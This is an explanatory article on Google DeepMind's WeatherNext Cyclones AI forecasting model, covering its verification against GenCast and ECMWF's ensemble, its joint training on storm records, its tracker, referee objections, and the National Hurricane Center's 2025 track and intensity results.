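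WeatherNext Cyclones beat GenCast in every combination of region size, variable, height and lead time when the researchers pooled by average, and in 99% of combinations when they pooled by highest value. In the preprint, the average improvement was 8.7% when pooling by average and 7.5% when pooling by highest value.

Another test uses quantities calculated from two of the model's outputs. Wind speed, for instance, combines the east–west and north–south winds, so it will be wrong if the two don't match. At short lead times, the model's CRPS for surface wind speed was about 10% better than GenCast's. For the thickness of a layer in the middle and upper atmosphere, which helps reveal a cyclone's warm core, it was about 15% better. The preprint's model had similar gains at short lead times, but they shrank to 1–2% at long lead times.

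Both tests show that the maps are more useful than GenCast's, but they don't show that the maps are physically correct. Another referee pointed out that calculated quantities, though important in themselves, are not the most direct way to measure how variables depend on each other.

A power spectrum splits a weather map into waves of different lengths and measures the strength of each. Blurred maps have too little strength at short wavelengths. The spectra of WeatherNext Cyclones generally match those of ECMWF's analyses, its best estimates of the actual weather, and in the preprint's results, the detail lasts through day 15. But matching spectra don't show that the detail is in the right place.

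The spectra of some variables, such as the height of the 500-millibar pressure level, also have a flaw, a small spike at a wavelength of about 100 km, close to the spacing of the mesh. The spike is orders of magnitude weaker than the strongest waves in the same map. In Alet and colleagues' preprint, the mesh is sometimes visible as a faint honeycomb pattern, most clearly in maps of humidity high in the atmosphere. The researchers suggest that 32 random numbers may be slightly too few, which would force neighbouring points to vary together more than they should.

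For the reply's last piece of evidence, the team ran a standard storm-tracking program on the model's weather maps. The program's track errors were close to those of the model's own cyclone forecasts. The program can follow a storm only if the low pressure and the warm air above it stay together from one map to the next, so this is good evidence that the maps are consistent in cyclones, which matter most for this model.

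The team did not answer every part of the objection. They reported that forecasts stayed stable for 15 days but left longer forecasts to future work. They included no direct test of physical balances, such as the one between pressure and wind. They called the success of training on separate points surprising and said a full explanation was beyond the paper's scope. The referee replied that the concerns had been "mostly addressed".

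For forecasts of up to 15 days, there now seems to be little doubt about the maps. They have passed several different tests, and their one clear defect is faint. The reason the method works is still uncertain, so a future version with a different network or more random numbers would need the same tests.

### How well it forecasts ordinary weather

The *Nature* study also tested the model on everyday weather around the world in 2023. Alet and colleagues scored each combination of variable, height and lead time separately:

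| Compared with | Combinations with a significantly better CRPS | Average improvement in CRPS | Average gain in lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | 99.8% | 7.3% | 18.8 hours |
| ENS | 99.2% | 10.8% | 26.2 hours |

The two rows are not quite comparable, because public data for ENS cover fewer heights and only two of the four daily forecasts. On that smaller set, the average improvement over GenCast was 6.5%. The researchers also compared all the forecasts with ECMWF's analyses rather than weather station measurements, and they converted ENS to the same coarse grid as the AI models. The results are therefore weak evidence about local detail that a finer grid might capture.

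ECMWF made the ENS grid finer in June 2023, midway through the test year. The preprint's FGN, which had no cyclone training but forecast general weather about as well as WeatherNext Cyclones, beat ENS by 12.0% before the upgrade and 9.7% after it. FGN kept most of its lead, and the upgrade may not account for the whole drop because the two periods also covered different seasons.

Much of the improvement over GenCast came from FGN's size and training. The small, single-step version matched or beat GenCast on 91% of combinations, with an average gain of 2.7%. Training it on several steps in a row raised the gain to 4%. The full version, with four larger networks and six-hour steps, reached 6.5%.

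The size of the spread was also realistic. In a well-calibrated ensemble, the members' typical distance from their average equals the typical error of that average, so the ratio of the two is 1. For Alet and colleagues' FGN, this ratio stayed very close to 1 at all lead times.

Training with CRPS does not guarantee this result. *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes an FGN trained on a grid more than ten times as coarse, using single three-day steps. As training went on, its scores on new data got worse and the spread of its forecasts became much too small. This is a sign of overfitting, in which a model learns the details of its training data too closely. Google's team also had to guard against overfitting, so they halved the weight of one group of variables as they made the model larger.

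For extreme weather, the preprint compared how useful forecasts from FGN and GenCast would be to someone deciding whether to pay for protection. FGN's forecasts were more useful for extreme surface winds, those above the 99.99th percentile for the place and time of year, and equally useful for extreme heat.

Models that take less computing to train have since come fairly close to FGN. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) describes an ensemble that took less than three days to train on older processors and beats ENS on nearly every measure. FGN's main score was still 6.3% better, but training FGN took more than 100 times as much computing.

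The FGN also improved forecasts of cyclone tracks before it had learned from any storm records. The team used the standard tracking program to find storms on its maps. At lead times of three to five and a half days, the average track was about as accurate as GenCast's at lead times 24 hours shorter. Part of this gain came from the six-hour steps, which make a storm easier for the program to follow, but a version with 12-hour steps still beat GenCast from two days onwards. The winds on the FGN's maps were still too weak, as in earlier AI models.

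## How the model learned storm strength from historical records

The network's weather maps are too coarse to show a hurricane's strongest winds, so the developers also trained it on the International Best Track Archive for Climate Stewardship (IBTrACS). The archive collects best tracks, which are experts' records of each storm's position, strength and size, from forecasting centres around the world. In WeatherNext Cyclones, one network learns to predict both these records and the next weather map.

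Google DeepMind puts the weather data at nearly 20 terabytes, while the storm archive covers fewer than 5,000 storms. In their replies to the referees, included in the study's *Peer Review File*, the developers argue that a separate program for converting weather maps into storm strength would have only those storms to learn from. They say that training on both sources together lets the network learn how the atmosphere behaves from the plentiful weather data and apply that knowledge to storms, which are rare.

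### Turning a table into maps

Each IBTrACS entry is a table row that lists the time and the storm's position, highest sustained wind, central pressure and size. The network produces maps, so the developers turn each row into a set of maps on the same quarter-degree grid as the weather data.

An imaginary hurricane centred at 15°N, 70°W, with winds of 100 knots and a central pressure of 955 millibars, would be represented by a set of maps. One map shows where storms exist. Its value is 0 over nearly the whole globe and rises smoothly to 1 at the hurricane's centre. A wind map holds 100 at grid points near the centre and is blank everywhere else, and a pressure map holds 955 at the same points. Twelve more maps give the wind radii, one for each of three wind speeds in each quarter of the storm. Another gives the distance from the centre to the strongest winds. Storms active at the same time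 share these maps.

Blank points do not count towards the training score. The wind map therefore gives the wind speed a storm would have if its centre were at a given point, and the existence map gives the chance that a storm is there. Uncertainty about a storm's position does not have to lower its forecast wind speed.

The bump has a radius of 120 km, so it covers roughly 60 of the grid's million points. The model can learn more from a bump than from a single point, and the bump's shape makes the error grow as the predicted bump moves away from the true one, which rewards precision. The developers also wanted the bumps of neighbouring storms to stay separate. They told the referees that storms in the record are always more than 240 km apart, but elsewhere in their replies they said that bumps could merge in the rare cases when two storms circle each other. They did not test other widths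 because each test would have required expensive retraining.

Even with the bump, storms occupy a tiny part of each map, so the training program gives extra weight to errors in predicting storm existence, wind speed and pressure.

A blank wind radius in the original table can mean that nobody estimated it or that the storm had no winds that strong. If a storm's highest wind is 45 knots, its 50-knot and 64-knot radii must be zero, so the developers fill in zeros where those are blank. After this step, about 1–2% of the radii are still missing.

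The single-pass design makes it easier to train on maps that are mostly blank. During training, GenCast's network receives a noisy copy of the map it has to predict. That copy can't contain blanks, and filling them with a placeholder number would reveal where the storm was. WeatherNext Cyclones receives only the two previous weather maps and has to infer the storm's position from them. The developers think GenCast's method could also work, but would probably need a lot of adjustment.

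### Six stages of training

The network spends most of its training on ordinary weather. The stages below come from Alet and colleagues:

| Stage | Data | Grid | Time step | Parts of the network that change | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ERA5 | 1° | 12 hours | All but the storm outputs | 400,000 |
| 2 | ERA5 | 1° | 6 hours | All but the storm outputs | 100,000 |
| 3 | ERA5 | 0.25° | 6 hours | All but the storm outputs | 32,000 |
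| 4 | ERA5 and storm records | 0.25° | 6 hours | Storm outputs only | 5,000 |
| 5 | ERA5 and storm records | 0.25° | 6 hours | All | 20,000 |
| 6 | ECMWF analyses and storm records | 0.25° | 6 hours | All | 18,000 |

The early stages take much less computing because they use a coarse grid with about one-sixteenth as many points as the final one. In the fourth stage, only the layers that produce the storm maps change. This warm-up probably protects the rest of the network, since new layers make large errors at first. From the fifth stage, the storm records can also change how the network represents the atmosphere. The records affect only the last 43,000 of 575,000 training steps, about 7%.

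The sixth and last stage prepares the model for live use. ERA5 uses observations from 12-hour windows, but a live forecast has to start from ECMWF's operational analysis, which uses a newer forecasting system and only the observations that arrived in time. This stage therefore replaces ERA5 with operational analyses from 2016 onwards. It also lengthens the training forecasts from one step to eight.

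Rainfall is an exception because accumulated rainfall is always zero in ECMWF's analysis, which is the starting point of a forecast. The network predicts rainfall but does not receive it as an input, and the training program still takes the correct values from ERA5.

The developers retrained the model for each test year, using only data from earlier years. For example, they used no data from after 2022 to train the version they tested on 2023 storms.

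### Following one storm through a forecast

A separate program, the tracker, turns the network's storm maps into a track by connecting the bumps from one map to the next. It also reads off the storm's properties.

For the imaginary hurricane, the tracker starts from the observed position, 15°N, 70°W. This position comes from forecasters' real-time estimates in live use and from IBTrACS in tests on past seasons. The network then produces its maps for six hours later, and the tracker searches the existence map near the old position. It rejects candidates with a value below 0.3 and checks that enough of the bump lies close to the proposed centre. In this example, it finds the new centre at 15.1°N, 71.2°W.

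This position lies between grid points, so the tracker blends the values at the four surrounding points, giving closer points more weight. If the winds, from west to east, are 98 and 102 knots at the two southern points and 100 and 104 knots at the two northern points, and the centre is a quarter of the way east and halfway north, the result is 100 knots. The tracker calculates the pressure and wind radii in the same way.

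The tracker then moves to the maps for six hours later and repeats the search from the new position. If the bump fades and no candidate passes the checks, the track ends. Otherwise it can continue for up to 60 steps, or 15 days. The tracker can also start a new track when a bump appears where no storm existed when the forecast began.

The developers chose the 0.3 cutoff by judgement rather than by testing alternatives. The bumps in the training data peak at 1, so they reasoned that a low cutoff would quickly remove weak candidates.

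Each ensemble member gets its own track, so a storm may die out in some members and survive in others. The average forecast uses only the members in which the storm still exists, and these must make up at least 30% of the ensemble. It therefore describes how strong the storm would be if it survived. A forecaster also needs to know in how many members the storm has died out.

### The upgrade of 25 September 2025

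For most of the 2025 season, forecasters received output from an earlier tracker. It averaged the storm's properties over grid points near the centre, rather than reading them at the centre itself, and gave more weight to points with higher existence values.

Averaging harmed the wind radii most, because the network predicts them for a storm centred at a precise point. Suppose the map gives a radius of 30 nautical miles at one point, 40 at the next and 50 at a third, where the centre lies. The correct reading is 50, but including either of the other points in an average lowers it. If the radii at the surrounding points were larger, the average would be too high.

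The developers put the new tracker into live use on 25 September. It reads the maps at the centre. It also removes unlikely candidates before each step, to stop a track from jumping to the wrong place. The neural network did not change.

Alet and colleagues compared the two trackers on Atlantic and eastern Pacific storms from 2025. The new tracker improved intensity forecasts noticeably and wind radius forecasts greatly, while track forecasts were similar. The forecasts NHC staff saw before the upgrade were therefore less accurate on storm size than the new tracker's results suggest. Hurricane Melissa came a month after the upgrade, so its forecasts used the new version.

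### Which parts made the difference

Two tests on 2023 storms separate the effect of training the network on storm records from the effect of reading its storm maps. Both use the standard tracking program, which finds storms on ordinary weather maps and estimates their winds from central pressure.

In the first test, Alet and colleagues ran this program on two sets of weather maps, one from the FGN trained only on weather and one from WeatherNext Cyclones. Training on storm records made tracks marginally more accurate at lead times of five and a quarter to seven days, a statistically significant difference, but had a negligible effect on intensity. Forecasts of everyday weather stayed about as accurate as before.

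The second test kept WeatherNext Cyclones as the network but replaced the standard tracking program with the model's own tracker. This consistently improved intensity forecasts and made tracks slightly more accurate at short lead times, because the model's tracker can place a centre between grid points. Rounding a position to the nearest point of a 28 km grid accounts for a substantial part of the error when the total error is small.

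Most of the improvement in intensity forecasts therefore came from producing storm strength as a separate output. The weather maps barely changed, and a program that used only the pressure in those maps made nearly the same intensity errors as before.

One of the referees asked why the developers needed joint training, since a good weather model followed by a separate storm model might do as well. In the *Peer Review File*, the developers call joint training "critical" and cite these tests. The standard tracking program uses storm records only to tune a formula for converting pressure to wind. The tests show that the learned storm maps beat that formula, but they do not compare joint training with a separate network trained on the same records.

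A later study comes closer to that comparison. In *TC-Next*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network with 3.6 million adjustable numbers. Each of WeatherNext Cyclones' four networks has about 184 million. The small network learned from GraphCast forecasts of western Pacific storms between 1990 and 2017. The researchers then ran it, without retraining, on WeatherNext Cyclones' ordinary weather maps for the 2025 season. It also received satellite images and each storm's observed positions and wind speeds over the previous day.

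TC-Next had lower intensity errors than the model's own tracker at every lead time from 6 to 24 hours. When both started from real-time storm estimates, TC-Next's average intensity error at 24 hours was 7.3 knots, compared with 9.5 knots for the tracker. Their track errors were nearly the same.

TC-Next had a considerable advantage because it started with the storm's observed wind speed, which WeatherNext Cyclones' network never receives. Wang and colleagues also scored individual ensemble members rather than the ensemble average that forecasters usually use. The test covered 29 storms in one ocean and only the first day of each forecast, when knowing the current strength helps most. The results are no reason to expect TC-Next to do better at three or five days, but they show that a separate network can produce good short-range intensity forecasts from the same weather maps.

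ECMWF also chose to add intensity afterwards, using the correction that Maier-Gerber and colleagues describe. Joint training clearly works, but the evidence that it is necessary is much weaker. The developers note that a single model is easier to maintain than two.

### Why coarse maps are enough

Forecasters had long assumed that accurate intensity forecasts needed a very fine grid. Google DeepMind describes the model's 28 km data as "100x coarser than traditional models", but the ratio depends on which traditional model is used for comparison. One 28 km cell covers the area of about 200 cells in the 2 km grid that NOAA's regional model HAFS uses around the storm, or about 10 cells in the 9 km grid of ECMWF's ensemble.

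The company says the result surprised scientists and that fully explaining it is an open research question. Part of the explanation is that WeatherNext Cyclones, unlike a physics-based model, doesn't have to simulate a storm's core to forecast its winds. It estimates them from everything else on the map, including pressure, temperature, humidity and the winds at 13 heights. After a referee objected to early wording that implied the model simulated the core, the developers wrote instead that it infers a storm's properties.

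A smaller version of the model makes this explanation more convincing. Its grid cells are about 111 km wide, so the eye and the ring of strongest wind can fit inside a single cell. A grid that coarse does not contain the peak wind, so the model cannot be getting it from its maps. Alet and colleagues found that this version did worse than the full model but still beat earlier models on most measures of track, intensity and size.

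TC-Next supports the same conclusion. It used only 12 weather variables, and removing the satellite images raised its 24-hour intensity error by just 0.15 knots in a test on storms from 2019 and 2020. The coarse weather maps and the storm's recent history contained most of the information useful for its forecasts.

Some of the weakness in AI-forecast storms that people had blamed on coarse grids comes from training. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* compares versions of an AI model that differ in their final training. A version trained on forecasts of several steps predicted tracks well but made storms far too weak. A version fine-tuned on single steps kept most of the improvement in track and had a much smaller intensity bias. Its intensity forecasts were about as good as those of ECMWF's physics-based model, and better beyond 36 hours.

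WeatherNext Cyclones is also trained to forecast several steps ahead, but its training rewards a realistic spread of outcomes. This may be why it avoids the same problem, though no test has isolated the cause.

None of this explains how much information about the core a coarse map can hold. Two storms could look alike on a 28 km grid and still have different peak winds. The developers found that the model's intensity errors grow with storm strength, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5. This is common among forecast models, but one would also expect it if coarse maps contain less information about the most extreme cores.

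### Storm forecasts do not affect the weather

At each step, the network produces a weather map and a set of storm maps, but only the weather map goes into the next step. The code discards the storm maps, according to *WeatherNext Cyclones*, the Hugging Face page for an adapted version of the released model.

The storm maps might therefore show a hurricane with winds of 130 knots while the weather map shows peak winds of 70. The next step would start from the weaker storm. A referee argued that the model was best understood as a global weather model with an added module for estimating storm properties, and that the paper's claim of a "paradigm shift" was overstated.

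The developers agreed that the storm forecasts have no effect on later weather and toned down several claims. They still argued that weather and storm forecasting influence each other through training. Their test supports this only weakly, since track forecasts improved only marginally, and only after five days.

The objection matters because a storm's strength can affect its path. GFS forecasts made Hurricane Otis too weak, and the simulated storm drifted offshore instead of hitting Mexico. WeatherNext Cyclones could in principle make a similar track error even when its separate output correctly predicts a strong storm. Its accurate tracks suggest this is uncommon, perhaps because its weather maps represent a storm's pressure and broad circulation better than its peak wind.

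The referee also worried that storm properties could jump from one step to the next, because the network does not receive its own previous storm forecast as input. The developers had left this input out on purpose. During training, the previous values would come from IBTrACS, which experts have revised, but a live forecast would have to start from rougher real-time estimates. The network might learn to rely on more accurate values than it would get in practice.

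The developers had only indirect evidence that the forecasts were smooth enough. Sudden jumps in wind speed would produce many false alarms for rapid intensification, and jumps in position would make the area at risk from strong winds unrealistically large. The developers saw neither problem, and forecasters had not complained of jumps. The developers could not rule out small inconsistencies, and they left the alternative design to future work.

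### Uneven records from different oceans

IBTrACS combines records from agencies that average wind speed over different periods. US agencies use one minute, while many others use ten, which gives a lower figure for the same storm. To avoid mixing the two, Alet and colleagues used the US values for every ocean. These come from the NHC and the Joint Typhoon Warning Center, a US military centre whose coverage includes the western Pacific and Indian Oceans.

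The network also learns from a second wind value based on records from agencies in China, India, Réunion and Australia. The developers used storms from 1979 to 2015 to work out how each agency's winds relate to the US values, then converted the agencies' winds accordingly and averaged them. The published tests don't use this second value.

A referee asked whether the model might wrongly apply patterns from the North Atlantic, which has many good records, to places like the Indian Ocean. In the *Peer Review File*, the developers call this "a valid concern" and accept that the model could learn biases from uneven data. They reply that the weather data are equally good everywhere and that the model improved on earlier models in every ocean. Maps of the errors from 2023 and 2024 support the second point, showing mostly uniform improvements over ECMWF's ensemble, with no clear dependence on the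 ocean or on distance from land.

But those tests use the same US records as the training. If the records overestimate certain Indian Ocean storms, a model that has learned to overestimate them too will get a good score. Satellite estimates can also fall far short when no aircraft has measured the storm, as they did with Otis. The maps are good evidence that the model reproduces US estimates in every ocean, but weaker evidence that it predicts the true wind equally well everywhere.

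The problem is worse for the distance from the centre to the strongest winds, which helps forecasters anticipate storm surge. Another referee pointed out that NHC only began checking this measurement after each Atlantic season in 2021, so most of the training data are of doubtful quality. The developers showed the referees results in which the model beat HAFS and ECMWF's ensemble at predicting this distance, but left those results out of the paper because the records were too few and too unreliable.

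## The 2025 season: how the National Hurricane Center tested and adopted the model

In March 2025, Ferran Alet and Tom Andersson previewed WeatherNext Cyclones at the NHC's headquarters in Miami. One hurricane specialist in the audience had written a paper suggesting that track forecasts might be near their limit. In *How we're using AI to help track and predict cyclones*, an article on Google's blog (Meares, 2025), Andersson recalled that the specialist called the model's performance "potentially revolutionary".

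NOAA, the NHC's parent agency, announced that under a research agreement, Google would send the centre cyclone forecasts in near real time and run a website for viewing them. NOAA would routinely evaluate new and updated versions of the model and publish the results jointly with Google.

The website, Weather Lab, opened to the public on 12 June 2025. According to Google DeepMind's *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (2025), it showed 50 scenarios for each storm, up to 15 days ahead, next to forecasts from Google's older AI models and ECMWF's physics-based ones. Visitors could also download more than two years of past forecasts and check them against what happened. Google cautioned that the site was a research tool and that people should rely on their national weather service for warnings. NHC forecasters were already seeing the live forecasts when the site opened.

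Before the 2025 season, Google tested the model on Atlantic and eastern Pacific storms from 2023 and 2024. It found that the model's five-day track forecasts were on average 140 km closer to the storm's actual position than those of ENS, and about as accurate as ENS forecasts made three and a half days ahead. The model's average intensity error was also lower than that of HAFS. Kate Musgrave and colleagues at Colorado State University also evaluated the model and found it at least as skilful as the best operational models on both track and intensity. Musgrave later co-authored the *Nature* study, so this was not a fully independent check. She said she wanted to see the results confirmed in live forecasts, where data can arrive late and estimates of a storm's position are rougher.

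Forecasters also influenced the website. Olivia Graham, a product manager at Google Research, showed it to an NHC forecaster, who pointed out that much of a forecaster's job concerns storms that have not formed yet. Google then built an "expert mode" for a group of trusted testers. It marks possible future cyclones with small circles. Each circle represents one ensemble member in 50, or a chance of about 2%.

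### The forecaster's six-hour cycle

NHC forecasters start a new forecast for every active storm at 00:00, 06:00, 12:00 and 18:00 UTC and publish it three hours later. They first work out where the storm is, how it is moving, and how strong and large it is. Satellites supply much of this information, and aircraft collect more by flying into or around storms that threaten land. Cangialosi and colleagues found that official track forecasts from 2021 to 2025 were more accurate when US watches or warnings were in force, and they believe the extra observations are the reason.

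The forecasters then turn to the guidance. Their charts show the average of WeatherNext Cyclones' ensemble as one line, GDMI, among those for the GFS, ECMWF's model, HAFS and the consensus aids. An experimental display at the centre could also show the ensemble's individual members and those of an AI ensemble that NOAA had developed.

In late September 2025, long-range models disagreed badly about the path of the storm that became Hurricane Imelda, partly because Hurricane Humberto was close enough to affect it. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* says the centre sent a jet around both storms on the same flight for the first time, to get more data into the models. The first official forecasts still brought Imelda closer to the southeastern US coast than it actually came.

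Forecasters also consider their forecast from six hours earlier. Emergency managers can't plan around a forecast that swings back and forth, so a forecaster may move the official track only part of the way towards a new cluster of model tracks and see whether the next runs shift the same way. Cangialosi and colleagues found that four- and five-day official Atlantic forecasts in 2023–2025 were notably steadier from one cycle to the next than those from the GFS, ECMWF's model and two leading consensus aids.

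### Why a fast model still arrives late

WeatherNext Cyclones can produce a 15-day forecast in about a minute on one of Google's AI chips, but it has to start from ECMWF's analysis of the current atmosphere, which takes hours to arrive. Its 12:00 run therefore misses the 15:00 deadline, as the GFS's does. Forecasters call such a run "late" guidance and use an adjusted version of the 06:00 run instead.

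Suppose the 06:00 run predicted that a hurricane would be at 20.0°N, 60.0°W at 12:00, with winds of 80 knots, but observations at 12:00 show it at 20.3°N, 60.5°W, with winds of 90 knots. In its simplest form, the adjustment moves the whole forecast track 0.3° north and 0.5° west and adds 10 knots to every forecast wind speed. The NHC's program also smooths the forecast before adjusting it, and accepts runs up to 12 hours old.

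The result is "early" guidance, which is ready in time. The final I in GDMI stands for "interpolated". The name dates from when some models gave output only at 12-hour intervals, and the NHC had to fill in the values between before it could shift a forecast by six hours.

Alet and colleagues call the adjustment "earlification". One of *Nature*'s referees described the term as "slightly obtuse", could not find it in earlier literature and asked them to link it to the established practice.

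The model's speed still helps. Alet and colleagues point out that ENS takes more than six and a half hours to reach forecasters, who therefore usually work from a run that is 12 hours old. WeatherNext Cyclones' latest usable run is only six hours old.

### Testing before the season and during it

In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett said that the NHC and its partners tested the AI tools thoroughly before forecasters used any of them for operational decisions. The tests of WeatherNext Cyclones included running it on storms from 2022 to 2024. Forecasters then watched how it performed on live storms, and as they gained experience they began to use it as one source of guidance among many.

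Hogsett wanted the model included even if it were no more accurate than the others, because AI and physics-based models work differently and so make different kinds of error. If both predict the same position for a storm, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two models with the same weaknesses.

Forecasters had reservations too. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, told Michigan Public's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025) that AI models are "something like a black box to a forecaster". With a physics-based model, a forecaster can often trace a bad track forecast to a feature such as a misplaced area of high pressure. Hogsett said researchers were still working on ways to show why an AI model had produced a given forecast. Forecasts from some of the AI models also did not reliably arrive on time.

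### Hurricane Erin

The model's first large live test was Hurricane Erin. Erin became a tropical storm on 11 August and soon lost most of its thunderstorms, according to The Eyewall's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season in review*. Its winds had reached 110 mph by early on 16 August and peaked at 160 mph that afternoon, making it a Category 5 hurricane. They rose by 75 knots in 24 hours, two and a half times the threshold for rapid intensification.

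Franklin scored the forecasts afterwards. *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025), by Michael Lowry, hurricane specialist at the Miami television station Local 10, reported that WeatherNext Cyclones had the lowest track and intensity errors up to three days ahead. Beyond three days, HAFS did better on both. The intensity result was surprising because no AI model had previously shown consistent skill at forecasting intensity.

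Lowry also found that the model, like many others, mistimed Erin's turn north and out to sea. The consensus aid HCCA predicted the turn better, even though its average track error was larger.

This can happen because track error measures only distance. A forecast that puts a storm on the right path but 60 miles behind its true position has the same error as one that puts it 60 miles to one side. Forecasters therefore split the error into an along-track part, which mostly reflects timing, and a cross-track part, which reflects direction. For a storm moving parallel to a coast, a cross-track error towards land matters far more than a delay.

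The model more likely missed the turn because its ensemble was averaged than because of how it was trained. If half the members turn a storm north on Monday and half on Tuesday, their average position follows a gentler curve than any single member's track. Lowry suggested that training had minimized the straight-line distance between forecast and storm, but that doesn't fit a network that learns from maps of where storms exist and whose training rewards a realistic spread.

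HCCA also cannot have been better on both parts of the error in every forecast. The two parts combine by Pythagoras's theorem, so its total error would then have been smaller in every forecast too. HCCA's advantage was probably in the forecasts made around the time of the turn, the ones people on the US coast cared about most.

One storm is also a small test, even if it produces many forecasts, because forecasts made six hours apart cover mostly the same weather. A model that represents the surrounding winds correctly will do well on dozens in a row. Franklin kept a running tally for the rest of the season. On 3 October, Franklin (2025) reported that the model was ahead on track and competitive on intensity. Ten days later, with about 80% of the season's results in, he declared it the winner on track and said intensity was "still too close to call".

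Hurricane Melissa followed at the end of the month. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reported that the model gave NHC forecasters extra confidence to issue unusually aggressive forecasts for the storm.

### The official results for track

The NHC published its full verification report on 30 March 2026. Each comparison covers the early guidance that forecasters could have used, and includes only cases that every listed model forecast. WeatherNext Cyclones' output was missing at the start of the season, so the comparisons leave out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific.

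These are the average track errors from Cangialosi and colleagues, in nautical miles:

| Forecast | Atlantic, 1 day | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | E. Pacific, 1 day | E. Pacific, 3 days | E. Pacific, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext Cyclones | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 | 27.5 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| NHC official forecast | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 | 27.3 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| HCCA, a consensus aid | 31.3 | 87.4 | 162.4 | 26.3 | 57.3 | 121.3 |
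| ECMWF physics-based model | 37.8 | 102.7 | 174.5 | 35.1 | 71.0 | 136.1 |
| HAFS (version A) | 45.1 | 107.1 | 180.2 | 32.7 | 85.4 | 163.1 |
| GFS | 46.0 | 128.6 | 362.3 | 30.0 | 78.2 | 159.1 |
| Simple baseline | 88.8 | 293.5 | 428.8 | 71.6 | 230.9 | 403.7 |

In the Atlantic, the model had a smaller average error than the official forecast at every lead time up to four days. The gap was 15% at one day and 18% at three, but only 2% at four. At five days HCCA did best and the official forecast came second.

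Cangialosi and colleagues say that the model "slightly outperformed" the official forecast at the shorter lead times. They were comparing skill, which measures improvement over a baseline, and at three days the model scored about 77% against 72% for the official forecast. The model's 18% lower error seems more than slight, but the gap looks small in terms of skill because both forecasts were so far ahead of the baseline.

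In the eastern Pacific, the model was as accurate as the official forecast for the first day and a half and more accurate after that. At four days, its error was 57 nautical miles, compared with 78 for the official forecast.

In the eastern Pacific, the model's four-day forecasts were as accurate as official forecasts made about 20 hours closer to the event, assuming the official error grows steadily between three and four days. By the same calculation, the model added about nine hours of lead time to three-day forecasts in the Atlantic. Google's "extra day" is relative to earlier models, most of which were less accurate than the official forecast.

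In the autumn, Gizmodo's *This AI Aced Hurricane Season in 2025* (2025) had reported a preliminary analysis of all 13 Atlantic storms by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami. It ranked Google's model first by a wide margin on both track and intensity, and the GFS last. The official figures also show a large gap between the two models. At five days, the GFS missed by 362 nautical miles on average, more than twice as far as WeatherNext Cyclones. But ECMWF's physics-based model was only about a mile behind WeatherNext Cyclones at that range.

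The GFS did poorly partly because of one storm, Melissa, which it repeatedly forecast to turn out to sea before reaching Jamaica. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reported that this raised the model's average Atlantic errors at four to seven days by roughly 20–30%. Without that increase, its five-day error would still be poor, at around 280 to 300 nautical miles. In the eastern Pacific, where Melissa did not affect the averages, the GFS was slightly better than HAFS at five days.

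The five-day averages come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, for a handful of long-lived storms. The top entries in the Atlantic's five-day column differ so little that their order could easily change in another season. The model's lead over the official forecast at two and three days is more convincing, because it comes from more forecasts and appears in both oceans.

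It is harder to tell whether the model improved the official forecasts. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts broke the centre's accuracy records at every lead time from one to five days. The storms there were somewhat easier to forecast than usual, but three-day skill, which adjusts for difficulty, still rose to 76% from an average of 69% over the previous five years. In the Atlantic it rose only from 70% to 71%. The improvement is consistent with forecasters having a good new source of guidance, but skill varies from year to year and nobody has published a test that isolates the model's effect.

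### The official results for intensity

The average intensity errors, in knots, are much closer together:

| Forecast | Atlantic, 1 day | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | E. Pacific, 1 day | E. Pacific, 3 days | E. Pacific, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext Cyclones | 9.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 | 8.6 | 12.9 | 16.7 |
| NHC official forecast | 9.3 | 14.6 | 20.4 | 7.9 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| HCCA, a consensus aid | 9.2 | 17.7 | 21.3 | 7.2 | 11.3 | 14.1 |
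| HAFS (version A) | 10.7 | 16.2 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 13.8 | 12.0 |
| GFS | 12.8 | 25.8 | 32.2 | 11.4 | 17.1 | 18.5 |
| ECMWF physics-based model | 14.8 | 29.6 | 35.3 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 26.0 |
| Simple baseline | 13.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 | 11.7 | 19.3 | 24.3 |

The Atlantic season was exceptionally difficult to forecast. It had three Category 5 hurricanes, the most since 2005, and the baseline's errors were up to 90% above their five-year average. WeatherNext Cyclones predicted intensity about as well as the official forecast. Its errors were smaller by less than a knot at 36, 48 and 60 hours, equal at 72 hours and larger at the other four lead times. Local 10 overstated this result when it wrote that the model beat the official intensity forecast at most lead times.

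Matching the official forecast was still impressive for a global model on a 28 km grid. For two-day forecasts in the Atlantic, the model's average error was 12.3 knots, compared with 15.5 for HAFS and 14.9 for HCCA.

The model did less well in the eastern Pacific, where the official forecast beat it at every lead time. It was the best individual model up to two days ahead, but HAFS was better after that, and clearly so at five days. In early November, Local 10 had reported, based on Franklin's preliminary scores, that the model was the top performer for track and intensity in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. The final tables don't support that claim for Pacific intensity.

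The current version of the model might have scored better, because for most of the season forecasters received output from the earlier tracker, which was worse at reading intensity. The comparison also leaves out Hurricane Erick, the eastern Pacific's fifth storm, which strengthened rapidly before it hit Mexico in June. Official forecasts badly underestimated Erick, and no score shows whether WeatherNext Cyclones would have done better.

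### ECMWF's AI model did well on track only

ECMWF also ran an AI model in 2025, and its results show that an AI model can forecast tracks well without matching WeatherNext Cyclones on intensity. Franklin and Mark DeMaria scored it across the Atlantic and eastern Pacific combined. According to Local 10, its track errors were smaller than those of both ECMWF's physics-based model and the official forecast. Its intensity forecasts were no better than the simple baseline.

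Lowry blamed the ERA5 data and training that minimizes average error, which had also weakened storms in earlier AI models. WeatherNext Cyclones had also been trained on storm records. The two models predicted the large-scale winds that steer a storm about equally well, but they differed in the part of the forecast that the storm records were meant to improve.

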